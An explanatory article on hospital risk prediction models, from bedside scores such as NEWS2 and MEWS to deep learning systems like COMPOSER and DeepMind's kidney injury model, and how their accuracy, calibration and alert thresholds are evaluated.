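# Deep learning for risk prediction in hospitals: testing, calibration, alert thresholds and patient outcomes

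## What does a hospital risk model do, and how does its score become an alert?

A hospital risk model is a computer program that estimates how likely a patient is to have a particular event, such as sepsis, kidney injury, cardiac arrest or death, within a set time, called the prediction horizon. It calculates this estimate, the risk score, from the vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, drugs and notes in the patient's electronic health record (EHR). Most systems recalculate the score throughout the hospital stay and alert staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. The alert is meant to bring a nurse or doctor to the bedside sooner than routine care would.

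The first scores of this kind, in the 1990s, were points that nurses could add up on paper. Developers now fit models to the records of past patients, using methods that range from logistic regression to deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns how to combine the data. Hospitals often get these models from the company that supplies their record software. The largest such company, Epic Systems, had 41.3% of the US inpatient market in 2025, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. Epic offers its customers a sepsis model and a general score for patients who are getting worse, the Epic Deterioration Index.

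### From the record to the bedside

Stanford Hospital in California built an alert system around the Epic Deterioration Index and introduced it on four general medical wards in 2021. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. The example below follows an imagined patient, a 76-year-old woman with pneumonia who is on oxygen and stable when she reaches the ward.

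Her nurse measures her pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and temperature and enters them in the record, and the laboratory adds her blood results. Every 15 minutes the index calculates a score between 0 and 100 from 31 measures in the record. A higher score means a higher risk that she will die in hospital, have a cardiac arrest, move to intensive care, or need the rapid response team, the critical care staff who come to ward patients who are getting worse. During the afternoon she breathes faster, her blood pressure drops, and her score climbs to 66. Stanford's threshold is 65, so the system alerts her nurse and her physician. The alert comes with instructions to hold a short joint meeting, a "huddle", work through a checklist of possible causes, and consider preventive steps, though none are required. They might change her antibiotic, give fluids and check on her more often. If these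 steps work, she won't need intensive care. Stanford had tested the index on events 6 to 18 hours ahead, to leave time for such steps.

Other hospitals follow the same steps with different tools. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists pop-up windows, dashboards, ranked worklists, links to ready-made sets of orders, and pages to a whole team. At Duke University Hospital, a deep learning model called Sepsis Watch updates its predictions every five minutes, and rapid response nurses follow the high-risk patients on a mobile dashboard.

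Each step from data to alert can fail. Vital signs and laboratory values often reach the record late or in inconsistent form, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*. If a nurse enters the two o'clock measurements at four, the score reflects the patient's condition two hours earlier. Even with prompt data, a deteriorating patient's score may never reach the alert threshold. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores at seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven system and found that a threshold of 65 on the Epic index would have picked up only 30% of deteriorations. A threshold of 54 caught more, but the median lead time, from the first correct alert to the event, was one hour (with missed events counted as zero).

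Staff may also ignore an alert that arrives on time. Amusa and colleagues report that an early warning score at two Duke hospitals produced 175,357 alerts in a year, and that nurses ignored 86% of them.

When staff check a patient after an alert, they may find nothing wrong. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2026), physicians reviewed 3,995 hospital stays in which a score called eCART had passed its threshold, and found true deterioration in 2,480. The rest were false alerts, such as when a patient's pulse jumped because they had got out of bed. Even when deterioration is real, a general score doesn't identify the cause, so staff still have to choose the treatment. Among the 622 deteriorating patients at one of the health systems, the reviewers judged that 300 needed antimicrobials, 231 a rapid infusion of fluid, and 93 a diuretic, which removes fluid.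 Some patients were already on the right treatment when their score rose, so an alert could do less to improve their care.

The last link is the outcome, and some patients get worse whatever staff do. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, reviewed the records of 43 deteriorations in Minnesota and judged that 23 were clearly not preventable and another 16 probably were not. This small sample suggests that even with perfect prediction, staff may have limited ability to improve outcomes.

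### Sepsis, kidney injury and clinical deterioration

Most hospital risk models aim at one of three targets, and the case for acting early differs between them.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Antibiotics attack the infection and fluids support the circulation, and both should help more before organs have failed than after. The Royal College of Physicians (2017), a British professional body, calls early recognition and treatment essential to reducing deaths. In figures it cites for 2,003 patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those whose first early warning score was low (0 to 4) died within 30 days, compared with 27.6% of those whose score was very high (9 or more). Sicker patients died more often, but these figures don't establish whether treating them some hours earlier would have lowered their risk to that of the low-scoring group.

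Acute kidney injury (AKI) is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors detect by a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, or a fall in urine output. Creatinine builds up only after the kidneys have begun to fail, so by the time it is clearly high, the damage may be a day or more old. No drug reliably reverses AKI, so care consists largely of removing its causes by stopping drugs that harm the kidneys, restoring blood pressure and fluid, or relieving a blockage. If the cause is one that staff can remove, a warning before creatinine rises would let them do so while there is more kidney function to save.

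Clinical deterioration, the broadest target, means any marked worsening. Researchers usually measure it as cardiac arrest, unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death. Abnormal vital signs are often present about 24 hours before transfer or death and sometimes go unnoticed, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. Edelson and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked delays in stepping up care to higher mortality, and in which transfer within four to six hours of the first danger signs appeared to help. These studies are observational, so patients transferred late may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their survival.

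Studies also define the outcome differently, so their accuracy figures are hard to compare. Stanford's outcome included calls to the rapid response team. Edelson and colleagues counted only intensive care transfer and death on the ward, while Byrd and colleagues also counted mechanical ventilation.

### Scores that staff can add up by hand

Nurses used point-based scores long before hospitals ran models on patient records. In all of these scores, each vital sign gets points according to how far it is from normal, and the total determines the response.

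The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) uses five measurements. Subbe, Kruger and colleagues tested it on emergency patients at a hospital in Wales in *Validation of a modified Early Warning Score in medical admissions* (2001). They set 5 as the critical score "from previous experience". Of the patients whose highest score was 5 or more, 30% later died, went to a higher-care unit or needed the cardiac arrest team, compared with 7.9% of those who never scored above 2.

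The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) followed in 2012, because British hospitals were using many different scores and staff who moved between them had to relearn the system. The current version, NEWS2, dates from 2017. It scores six measurements and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. A total of 5 or 6 triggers an urgent review, and 7 or more triggers an emergency one. A single measurement that scores 3 points also triggers an urgent review by a ward doctor, even if the total is below 5.

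The imagined patient, at the time of her alert, would score as follows.

| Measurement | Her value | MEWS points | NEWS2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate per minute | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | not used | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | yes | not used | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 105 | 0 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 104 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature | 38.3 °C | 0 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 | 0 |
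| Total | | 3 | 8 |

The same patient is below the critical score on MEWS but needs an emergency review on NEWS2, because the designers of the two scores chose different measurements and set the bands in different places.

For NEWS, a working group took the weights of earlier scores and adjusted them using clinical opinion. The resulting weights can be wrong for particular patients. Some people with chronic lung disease have a target oxygen saturation of 88 to 92%. Under the original NEWS, such a patient could score 3 points for low saturation and 2 for extra oxygen, enough to trigger an urgent review even though their saturation was within the target range. NEWS2 added a second oxygen scale for these patients.

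A statistical model replaces opinion with weights that a computer fits to past patients. In logistic regression the program multiplies each input x by a weight b, adds the results to a constant a, and converts the sum into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The Epic Deterioration Index uses ordinal logistic regression, a form of logistic regression for outcomes ranked by severity, here no event, escalation of care, and death. eCART is a gradient-boosted model, made up of many small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before it. Neither is deep learning, although published studies describe both as artificial intelligence. Sepsis Watch uses a deep neural network, which learns its own combinations of the raw data.

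### Counting right and wrong alerts

The same measures of accuracy apply to all of these scores, from MEWS to a neural network. Most of these measures come from a table with two rows and two columns. The table below uses the counts that Edelson and colleagues give for NEWS at a threshold of 7, across 362,926 hospital stays.

| | Patient deteriorated | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached 7 (alert) | 11,238 | 40,253 |
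| Score stayed below 7 (no alert) | 5,455 | 305,980 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the score flags, here 11,238 of 16,693, or 67%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the score leaves unflagged, here 88%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by the event. Of 51,491 stays with an alert, 22% ended in deterioration. The number needed to evaluate (NNE) is 1 divided by PPV. It is the average number of alerts staff must check to find one true case, here between four and five.

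Most of the alerts were false despite a specificity of 88%, because patients who stay well far outnumber those who deteriorate. The figures also depend on whether researchers count whole stays, as in the table, or single scores, of which each patient has many.

All four measures change with the threshold. Byrd and colleagues tested the Epic index on more than four million individual scores from eight hospitals. At a threshold of 37.4, the index had a sensitivity of 50%, and staff would have had to check 48 high scores to find one true case. Raising the threshold to 68.3 reduced the number of checks per true case to 10, but sensitivity fell to 8%.

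### Ranking, probability and benefit

To judge a model without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a random patient with the event a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Yale comparison eCART reached 0.895, NEWS 0.829, the Epic index 0.808 and MEWS 0.757, so a score that a nurse can work out on paper ranked patients better than the Epic model did. (Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on eCART, which came first, but they have no such stake in NEWS.)

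AUROC measures only discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is a separate property, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 10% risk, about 10% of them have the event.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can rank patients well but estimate their risks badly. Dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order. But a patient with a 40% risk now appears to have a risk of 0.4%, and a hospital that alerts at 20% would never send an alert. Conversely, a model that gave every patient in the Yale data the average risk of 4.6% would be well calibrated but useless for deciding whom to see first. The Epic index in Minnesota had a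 milder form of the first problem. Its AUROC for single scores was 0.76, which Byrd and colleagues call acceptable, but its risk estimates were consistently too high.

A model can have good discrimination and calibration without helping patients. Van Calster and colleagues argue that these two properties cannot justify using a model in practice, because neither accounts for the harm of a missed case or an unnecessary treatment. Edelson and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether any of the six scores finds deterioration that clinicians have not yet noticed. If a nurse is already calling the rapid response team when the alert arrives, the alert counts as a true positive but does not change the patient's care. Researchers can measure benefit only by comparing outcomes for patients with and without the alerts, and that comparison tests much more than the model.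 Gallo and colleagues state that their study of outcomes at Stanford evaluated the index, the alert and the huddle together and did not try to identify which part made a difference.

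## How do deep learning models read a health record, and do they predict better than simpler models?

A model needs numbers in a fixed layout, which a health record does not have. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) point out in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* that nurses may chart a heart rate every few minutes while they resuscitate a patient and every few hours overnight. A blood test may appear twice in a day or not at all. Before choosing a model, whether a neural network or something simpler, developers have to decide how to divide the record into time intervals and what to enter where nobody took a measurement.

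### Filling the gaps in the record

The usual method is to cut the hospital stay into equal time bins. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how COMPOSER, a deep learning model for sepsis from the University of California San Diego, fills one-hour bins. If a bin holds several values of the same measurement, the software takes the median. If it holds none, the software repeats the last known value, or enters an average if there is no earlier value.

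Four hours of two measurements for the imagined woman with pneumonia would look like this. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

| Time | Pulse in the record | Pulse in the input | Hours since measured | Lactate in the record | Lactate in the input | Hours since measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 88 | 88 | 0 | none | average | never measured |
| 14:00 | none | 88 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
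| 15:00 | none | 88 | 2 | none | 2.4 | 1 |
| 16:00 | 104 | 104 | 0 | none | 2.4 | 2 |

At 15:00 the input still has a pulse of 88, although her heart may already be beating faster. Developers therefore add a column for how old each value is, or a missingness flag that is 1 for a real measurement and 0 for a filled gap.

These extra columns carry information of their own. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they already suspect sepsis, so a network can learn to raise the risk whenever someone has ordered one. That improves accuracy at the hospital that supplied the data, but it partly measures the doctors' suspicion, and another hospital may order tests by different habits. COMPOSER's developers tried to limit the effect. Instead of giving the network the age of each value directly, they multiply the value by a weight that shrinks with age:

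weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24)))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and α is a number the network learns separately for each variable. With α at its starting value of 1, a new result has a weight of 1, which falls to 0.88 after six hours, 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two days. Because the developers first rescale every variable to an average of zero, an old result fades towards the average patient's value. The network can learn a larger α for a variable that changes quickly, which makes its results fade sooner.

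Other teams handle missing measurements differently. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks*, predicted AKI at two Korean hospitals from data grouped by day, including the mean, highest and lowest value of each vital sign. They filled gaps with earlier values but excluded patients who lacked the baseline measurements, so their results don't cover people with very sparse records. Uddin and colleagues leave gaps unfilled by representing each stay as a graph, a network of linked points, that includes only the tests that were ordered.

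Developers must also check that every input was available at the time of prediction. Uddin and colleagues included the total length of stay in an earlier version of their model for deaths in intensive care, but this is unknown until the stay ends. Longer stays are associated with more deaths, so the model was using future information to predict them. They removed length of stay, along with diagnosis codes, which hospitals typically assign at discharge.

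### Recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers

All three kinds of network consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, which lets the network represent patterns that a weighted sum alone cannot. The last layer usually works like logistic regression, except that its inputs are features the earlier layers calculated.

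To train a network, developers label each time bin in past records by whether the event followed within the prediction horizon. The software then gives each prediction a penalty. If the event happened, the penalty is −log(p), where p is the predicted probability, so a prediction of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.30. If the event did not happen, the penalty is −log(1 − p). The software repeatedly makes small adjustments to all the weights to reduce the total penalty.

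A recurrent network processes the bins in order and keeps a running summary of the stay, a list of numbers known as the hidden state. At each bin it combines the new measurements x with the previous state h:

h(now) = g(W·x(now) + U·h(before) + b)

W and U are tables of learned weights, b is a constant and g is the curved function. At 16:00 the woman's new state would combine her pulse of 104 with what remains from earlier hours, and the last layer would turn that state into a risk. Simple recurrent networks tend to lose old information after many steps. Two common variants, the LSTM and the GRU, add gates, learned values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep. Recurrent networks suit continuous monitoring because each new bin requires only one more update.

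A convolutional network slides a short filter along the sequence. For example, a filter covering four hours of pulse might have the weights −1, 0, 0 and +1. On the woman's values of 88, 88, 88 and 104 it gives 16, the rise from the first value to the last. Because the filter slides along the sequence, it can detect such a rise anywhere in the stay. The network learns the weights of many filters at once, across several measurements. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier layers and so cover longer stretches of the stay. A final step condenses the results into one list of features, from which the network calculates the risk.

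A transformer compares every entry in the sequence with every other entry. For each pair, it calculates an attention weight, which sets how much one entry contributes to the updated version of the other. The weights used to update each entry add up to 1. When updating today's creatinine result, for example, a transformer might put a weight of 0.6 on a kidney-damaging antibiotic from two days ago, 0.3 on yesterday's creatinine and 0.1 on everything else. A transformer can therefore link distant events directly, without passing information through all the bins between them. This takes a lot of computation, because a record with 1,000 entries has a million pairs. Transformers also need the time of each entry as an extra input, because the comparison itself doesn't depend on the order of the entries.

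### Event tokens and pretrained models

Transformers can work without time bins. Developers write the record as a list of event tokens, similar to words in a text, such as "vancomycin given", "creatinine in the highest tenth" or "six hours pass". A test that nobody ordered produces no token, so developers have no missing values to fill in.

This format allows pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a very large set of records before anyone chooses an outcome to predict. ETHOS, a research model, works this way, and so do the models Epic has trained on Cosmos, a pool of patient records from hospitals that use its software. To estimate a risk, the model generates many possible continuations of a patient's record and counts how many contain the event. If 12 out of 100 include a transfer to intensive care within 48 hours, the estimated risk is 12%.

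One pretrained network can therefore estimate the risk of many events, whereas a conventional model needs a labelled outcome for each. Rare events are harder to estimate. If a patient's true risk of cardiac arrest is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 generated continuations of the record will contain one, and the estimate will be zero. Generating thousands of continuations solves this, but the hospital must pay for that computation every time it updates a patient's score.

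### DeepMind's kidney injury model

In 2019, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs published the best-known early demonstration of deep learning on hospital records. They developed a model to predict acute kidney injury (AKI) using the records of 703,782 adults from 172 inpatient and 1,062 outpatient sites.

The model divides each day into four six-hour blocks, plus a fifth for events that have a date but no time. Besides the current block, it can use a summary of the previous 48 hours and of a longer history, either six months or five years. One part of the network compresses these entries into a shorter list of numbers. A penalty during training pushes many of that part's weights to zero, so it relies on fewer inputs. The compressed list goes to a recurrent highway network, a gated recurrent network with several layers at each time step. This network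 outputs the probability of acute kidney injury (AKI) within the next 48 hours.

The network also forecasts the results of relevant blood tests. Training on several related tasks can help a network find features useful for all of them, and the forecasts give clinicians more concrete information than a risk percentage. The team added a measure of the model's confidence and a list of the record entries that most affected each prediction. After training, they adjusted the probabilities with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the frequency of AKI observed at about that score, while keeping patients in the same order of risk.

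At a threshold that gave two false alerts for every true one (a PPV of 33%), the team reported that the model predicted 55.8% of all inpatient AKI episodes and 90.2% of those after which the patient needed dialysis. Predictions counted if they came up to 48 hours ahead. A warning a few hours ahead therefore counted the same as one two days ahead, although the earlier warning gives a doctor much more time to stop a harmful drug.

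About 49% of the false alerts came during admissions in which the patient did have AKI, but the alert came either more than 48 hours before the injury or after it. An early alert might still prompt useful precautions, but one that comes after the injury is too late to prevent it.

Veterans are an unusual population. Women made up only 6.38% of the patients, and the model was less accurate for them, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*, which reports on a later test that confirmed the problem. The 2019 study also used only past records, and no clinician received the alerts, so it could not measure any effect on patients. The team did not release the confidential data or the code for their experiments, which depended on proprietary software, so other researchers have had to rebuild the model before testing it.

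### COMPOSER and the "indeterminate" patient

An ordinary neural network produces a probability for any input, even one very unlike its training data. A patient with hardly any laboratory results still gets a risk score, and the score doesn't show how little data it is based on. COMPOSER checks each input first and makes no prediction if the patient is too different from those in its training data.

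The model updates its prediction every hour using 40 variables and is designed to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. Its developers used the timing of orders for blood cultures and antibiotics to define when suspicion began, so the target depends partly on when doctors acted. They trained the model in San Diego and tested it there and at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, using 515,720 patient stays in total. The network is small, with a 40-unit encoder layer that condenses the input into 40 numbers and a 25-unit layer that then estimates the risk.

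The check takes place between those two layers and uses a statistical method known as conformal prediction. The developers stored two reference sets of encoded examples from the training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. They chose examples according to how complete the data were and how well the model had predicted them. For each new input, the software does the following:

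1. It measures how closely the 40 numbers match each example in a reference set, using the angle between the two lists of numbers.
2. It adds up the matches to get a strangeness score, which is higher when the new input is less like the set.
3. It calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as strange as the new input. This share is the p-value.
4. It repeats the process with the other reference set.

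The model estimates a risk if the p-value for either set is above 0.05. Otherwise, it labels the patient "indeterminate" for that hour. Suppose each set has 1,000 examples. If 30 of the sepsis examples are at least as strange as the patient, the first p-value is 0.03, which is too low. If 200 of the other examples are at least as strange as the patient, the second p-value is 0.20, so the model still estimates a risk.

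In intensive care, the check rejected 25 to 28% of the hours that did not precede sepsis and 12 to 14% of those that did. Rejection was less common in emergency departments. The greatest safety concern is a patient with sepsis whose relevant hours are all rejected. This was rare, affecting 1.1% of patients with sepsis in the median cohort.

Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with an ordinary network of similar size. Among Emory's intensive care patients, the ordinary network gave 0.296 false alerts per patient per hour and COMPOSER gave 0.043. In a 20-bed unit, that is about six false alerts an hour versus just under one. PPV rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, which is hard to reconcile with an 85% drop in false alerts. If both models caught about the same share of cases, PPV should have risen several-fold. The ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old values, so the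 comparison does not isolate the effect of the conformal check.

The developers also acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating out cases with too little data, for which staff could order more tests.

### Deep networks against simpler models

In a fair comparison, the models use the same patients, information and outcome, and developers take equal care over each model. Many published comparisons do not meet this standard. For example, COMPOSER, a neural network, outperformed gradient-boosted trees, but it used 40 variables, including laboratory results, while the trees used only six vital signs. The laboratory results alone could explain the difference in performance.

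Kim and colleagues trained a recurrent network and gradient-boosted trees on the same 69,081 patients to predict acute kidney injury (AKI) within seven days, then tested both on patients from a second hospital. The network had an AUROC of 0.84 and the trees 0.82. This means that in every 100 pairs of one patient who developed AKI and one who did not, the network ranked about two more pairs correctly than the trees did.

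The network also predicted slightly better than a tree model in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 27,062 intensive care patients in Boston and 33 outcomes, including death, organ failure and the need for particular drugs. The network used 801 features that summarised the patient's condition and trends, as a tree model would, instead of processing the vital signs and blood results as a sequence. Its advantage therefore can't have come from better use of the order of events.

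Uddin and colleagues found the reverse when they used records from the same Boston hospital to predict death in hospital among patients who had already spent 48 hours in intensive care. Gradient-boosted trees ranked patients by risk slightly better than their graph network did. The network used every observation and its time, while the trees used only age, sex and six summary figures for each variable (the last value, mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and count).

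| Study | Event | Deep network, AUROC | Tree model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | AKI within 7 days, second hospital | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Kim and colleagues | More severe AKI, second hospital | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| López Alcaraz and colleagues | Average of 33 intensive care outcomes | 0.858 | 0.846 |
| Uddin and colleagues | Death after 48 hours in intensive care | 0.878 to 0.900 | Higher by 0.007 to 0.011 |

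Gradient-boosted trees also predicted AKI in intensive care better than an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, when researchers counted falls in urine output as well as rises in creatinine as signs of AKI. The trees, which used added features describing change over time, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 65.7%, compared with 62.6% for the LSTM. This area summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity.

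One recent result differs sharply from these. In a 2026 Korean simulation, *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, deep networks reached AUROCs of 0.956 to 0.963 at outside hospitals, compared with 0.630 to 0.686 for gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression. Trees reached 0.82 at an outside hospital in the study by Kim and colleagues, so the wide gap may be due more to how the simpler models were set up, or to differences between the hospitals' data, than to any general advantage of deep learning.

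The graph network shows how such gaps can arise. Uddin and colleagues first credited its performance to a design that treated different types of link separately. When they audited that work, they found the leaked length of stay, and also that their simpler models had been considerably weaker than well-built ones. They then corrected a basic flaw in the input. The summary figures had no variable labels, so the network could distinguish a heart rate from an oxygen saturation only by the range of the numbers. Labelling each variable and scaling it separately raised AUROC from 0.846 to 0.896 on the most recent Boston patients, and from 0.699 to 0.809 across 205 other hospitals. After that, treating link types separately made a difference of less than 0.005. Correcting the input made several times more difference than choosing between the network and the trees.

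Deep learning has a clearer advantage with raw signals, which are hard to reduce to a few summary numbers. López Alcaraz and colleagues added a 10-second electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and processed the waveform with a second network. The average AUROC rose only from 0.858 to 0.865, but the gain was statistically significant for 14 of the 33 outcomes and large for a few. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.76 for severe lack of oxygen and from 0.81 to 0.92 for cardiac arrest, although the cardiac arrest estimate is less certain because only 204 of the 63,001 samples preceded an arrest.

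The comparison of six scores on general wards at Yale New Haven included no deep network, but it shows how much the choice of score and threshold matters. The AUROC of eCART, the gradient-boosted model, was 0.066 higher than that of NEWS, a wider gap than any in the table above. Edelson and colleagues also set each score's threshold to match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5. At that threshold, eCART found 66 fewer deteriorating patients than NEWS but flagged 41,540 fewer patients overall. At a higher threshold, matched to the specificity of a NEWS of 7, eCART found 1,473 more deteriorating patients while flagging 4,809 fewer patients overall, and its median lead time was 11 hours, compared with 8 for NEWS.

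However, the Epic index did worse than NEWS even though it was fitted to data. At thresholds matched to a NEWS of 5, the PPV was 6.3% for the Epic index and 17.3% for eCART, so staff would have to check about 16 high Epic scores to find one true case, compared with about six for eCART. A hospital choosing between products would learn more from testing them this way on its own patients than from knowing which type of algorithm each uses.

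General-purpose language models can also estimate a patient's risk from a written description, without special training. López Alcaraz and colleagues tested language models and intensive care clinicians on a subset of their cases. The tasks included predicting death during the stay, mechanical ventilation, kidney failure and the need for drugs that raise blood pressure. The specialised network outperformed both groups. With its predictions available, the clinicians' Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) rose by 12% on average, and the language models' rose by 16%. The clinicians judged past cases from a research database and could not examine the patients, so they lacked much of what a nurse or doctor on the unit would know.

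## How should a model that runs all day be tested?

Most of the comparisons so far rest on AUROC. Before a ward starts using a model, its staff need to know how many alerts to expect each shift, how many will be correct, and how long before the event they will arrive. *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* points out that the usual accuracy measures do not provide this kind of information.

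*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) compares two illustrative scores for general wards, one with an AUROC of 0.93 and the other with 0.88. The score with the higher AUROC finds 85% of deteriorations, but even at its most precise threshold, staff must check nine patients for each true case. With the other score, staff find 70% of deteriorations and check three patients for each true case. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it combines results from every possible threshold, including many that would produce too many false alerts for any hospital to use.

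### From specificity to false alerts

PPV depends on sensitivity, specificity and the event rate, which is the share of predictions that the event follows. Suppose a model makes N predictions and the event rate is e. Then:

true alerts = N × e × sensitivity

false alerts = N × (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)

PPV is the number of true alerts divided by all alerts, so N cancels out:

PPV = (e × sensitivity) / (e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity))

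*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026) describes a model that combines a recurrent network for vital signs and laboratory results with a language model for radiology reports. Every hour, the model estimated the risk that an intensive care patient in Boston would die, start drugs to raise blood pressure, or start mechanical ventilation within 24 hours. Its AUROC was 0.786. At the chosen threshold, its sensitivity was 26.6% and its specificity was 97.7%. Of the hourly predictions, 2.8% preceded an event.

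Out of 10,000 predictions, 280 precede an event, and the model flags 26.6% of those, or about 74. The other 9,720 do not precede an event, and the model wrongly flags 2.3% of those, or about 224. PPV is therefore 74 / (74 + 224), or 25%, which means about three false alerts for every true one. The model also fails to flag nearly three-quarters of the predictions that precede an event.

With the same sensitivity and specificity, PPV would be 5.5% on a quieter ward where only 0.5% of predictions precede an event, with 17 false alerts for every true one. At an event rate of 10%, it would be 56%. Small changes in specificity can also change PPV substantially. Romero-Brufau and colleagues calculate that with an event rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 99%, lowering specificity from 99% to 96% halves PPV, from about two-thirds to one-third.

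### What the precision-recall curve adds

A precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity at every threshold. (Machine learning researchers call PPV "precision" and sensitivity "recall".) Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend it for rare events. They compare a classifier's results on two sets of 20 cases. Sensitivity and specificity are 60% in both sets, but PPV is 60% in the set with ten positive cases and only 33% in the set with five.

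Random guessing gives an area under this curve (AUPRC) equal to the event rate, whereas it always gives an AUROC of 0.5. Sadanandan's model has an AUPRC of 0.191, about seven times the 0.028 that guessing would achieve. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the event rate, and hospitals with different event rates can't compare their figures directly.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the rarity of events is not a reason to prefer AUPRC to AUROC, though many researchers treat it as one. AUROC penalises all ranking mistakes equally, while AUPRC penalises those near the top more. Suppose a model ranks ten patients by risk, and the two who deteriorate are in second and eighth place. Moving either of them up one place raises AUROC from 0.56 to 0.63. AUPRC, calculated as the average PPV at the two patients' positions,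 starts at 0.38. It rises to 0.63 if the patient in second place moves to first, but only to 0.39 if the one in eighth moves to seventh.

This emphasis on the top of the list suits a team that can visit only a few patients. It is less suitable when a missed event does much more harm than an unnecessary check, because the patients most likely to be missed are further down. McDermott and colleagues also found that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups with higher event rates. In a simulation of two groups with event rates of 5% and 1%, choosing by AUPRC improved ranking in the higher-rate group. It also worsened ranking in the lower-rate group under the more realistic of two procedures.

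Van Calster and colleagues advise against AUPRC, partly because it ignores true negatives, the patients whom the model correctly does not flag. They also reject the claim that AUROC is misleading for rare events, since it was not designed to account for the consequences of errors. Romero-Brufau and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity at each plausible threshold, together with PPV, NNE or the expected number of alerts. This advice is the most useful to a hospital, which will run the model at one threshold and needs the figures for that threshold.

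### Scores, alerts, events and stays

PPV and sensitivity also depend on what researchers count. They can count single scores, whole stays, events, or only the alerts that staff would receive. In Sadanandan's data, 2.8% of hourly predictions preceded a new event within 24 hours, but 48% of stays included a deterioration.

The invented patient below is recovering from bowel surgery and moves to intensive care at 08:00 the next day. A model scores him every two hours, with an alert threshold of 65. After each alert, the software sends no more for six hours.

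| Time | Hours before transfer | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 24 | 31 | |
| 10:00 | 22 | 68 (he has just got out of bed) | yes |
| 12:00 | 20 | 34 | |
| 14:00 | 18 | 38 | |
| 16:00 | 16 | 51 | |
| 18:00 | 14 | 66 | yes |
| 20:00 | 12 | 70 | silenced |
| 22:00 | 10 | 59 | |
| 00:00 | 8 | 55 | |
| 02:00 | 6 | 62 | |
| 04:00 | 4 | 74 | yes |
| 06:00 | 2 | 79 | silenced |

With a prediction horizon of 12 hours, the last six scores on the list should be high. Three of them are, so sensitivity per score is 50%. The model gave five high scores in total, so PPV per score is 60%. Staff received only three alerts, and only the one at 04:00 came within 12 hours of the transfer, so PPV per alert is 33%. The model detected the only event, so sensitivity per event is 100%. The one patient it flagged was transferred, so PPV per stay is also 100%.

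The prediction horizon changes these results again, even though the scores and alerts stay the same:

| Horizon | PPV per score | Sensitivity per score | PPV per alert | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 40% | 67% | 33% | 4 hours |
| 12 hours | 60% | 50% | 33% | 4 hours |
| 24 hours | 100% | 42% | 100% | 22 hours |

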